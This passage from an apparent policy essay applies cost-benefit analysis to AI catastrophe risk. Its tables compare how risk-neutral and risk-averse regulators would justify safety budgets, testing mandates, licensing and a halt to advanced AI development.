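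| Yearly spending that halves the risk | Best yearly budget, risk-neutral | Best yearly budget, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 4% | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| 10% | Nothing | 10% |

If safety work is very effective, both planners spend little, because a small budget removes nearly all the danger. If it is very ineffective, the risk-neutral planner spends nothing, while the risk-averse one spends a tenth of GDP. The largest budgets are somewhat too high because the calculation ignores that each further dollar is harder for people to give up, but the pattern does not depend on this simplification. Risk aversion makes the biggest difference when safety spending is ineffective, which is also when a government has the most reason to look for a better way to spend the money.

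### Which AI rules does risk neutrality already support?

Shulman, Thornley and Jones write mainly about spending, but a government can test a regulation the same way. At $10 million a life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so removing a 1% risk that they all die is worth $33 trillion. The table shows how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to justify its total cost, without discounting.

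| Total cost of the rule | 1% danger, risk-neutral | 1% danger, risk-averse | 0.1% danger, risk-neutral | 0.1% danger, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 3% | 1.2% | 30% | 12% |
| $10 trillion | 30% | 12% | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |

Mandatory testing, incident reports and protection of models against theft might cost billions or tens of billions of dollars. A risk-neutral regulator should adopt such rules if they remove even a few thousandths of the risk of catastrophe, so justifying them doesn't require risk aversion. A long halt to the most advanced systems could cost trillions of dollars, including the value of income and cures that people would get later or never. She could still support a halt if the risk were 1% or more and the halt removed a third of it. If the risk were 0.1%, neither she nor her risk-averse colleague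 could justify a cost of $10 trillion.

The two regulators disagree only about rules whose risk-neutral expected benefit is between about 40% and 100% of their cost. A $10 trillion halt falls in that range if the danger is 1% and the halt removes between 12% and 30% of it. Other attitudes to risk give other ranges. A regulator who raises the number of deaths to the power 1.2 might count extinction ten times as heavily as a risk-neutral regulator would, and so accept a rule whose risk-neutral benefit is only a tenth of its cost. One who uses Fleurbaey's function with a square root would count extinction half as heavily, and so require a risk-neutral benefit of at least twice the cost.

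For most rules, then, the harder question is how much of the danger they would remove. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), since revoked, warned agencies against assuming full compliance when the evidence suggests otherwise. If a testing rule would remove 10% of the danger with full compliance, but the developers responsible for half the danger evade it, it removes only 5%. At a cost of $1 trillion, such a rule still passes a cost-benefit test if the danger is 1%, but fails under both risk neutrality and risk aversion if the danger is 0.1%.

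Agencies also had to treat costs and benefits consistently. If developers would run the same tests anyway, to satisfy their customers or another country's law, an agency could not leave out the cost of the tests but count their safety benefits. OMB noted that safety licences can keep out new competitors and let established firms charge more. An agency that licensed AI developers would have to count any resulting price increase as a cost of the rule.

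A rule might increase the danger, for example by driving development to firms or countries that take less care. A risk-neutral regulator subtracts the expected harm from the expected benefit. A risk-averse regulator must give the added danger the same extra weight as the danger removed, so if the rule raises the risk on balance, greater risk aversion strengthens the case against it.
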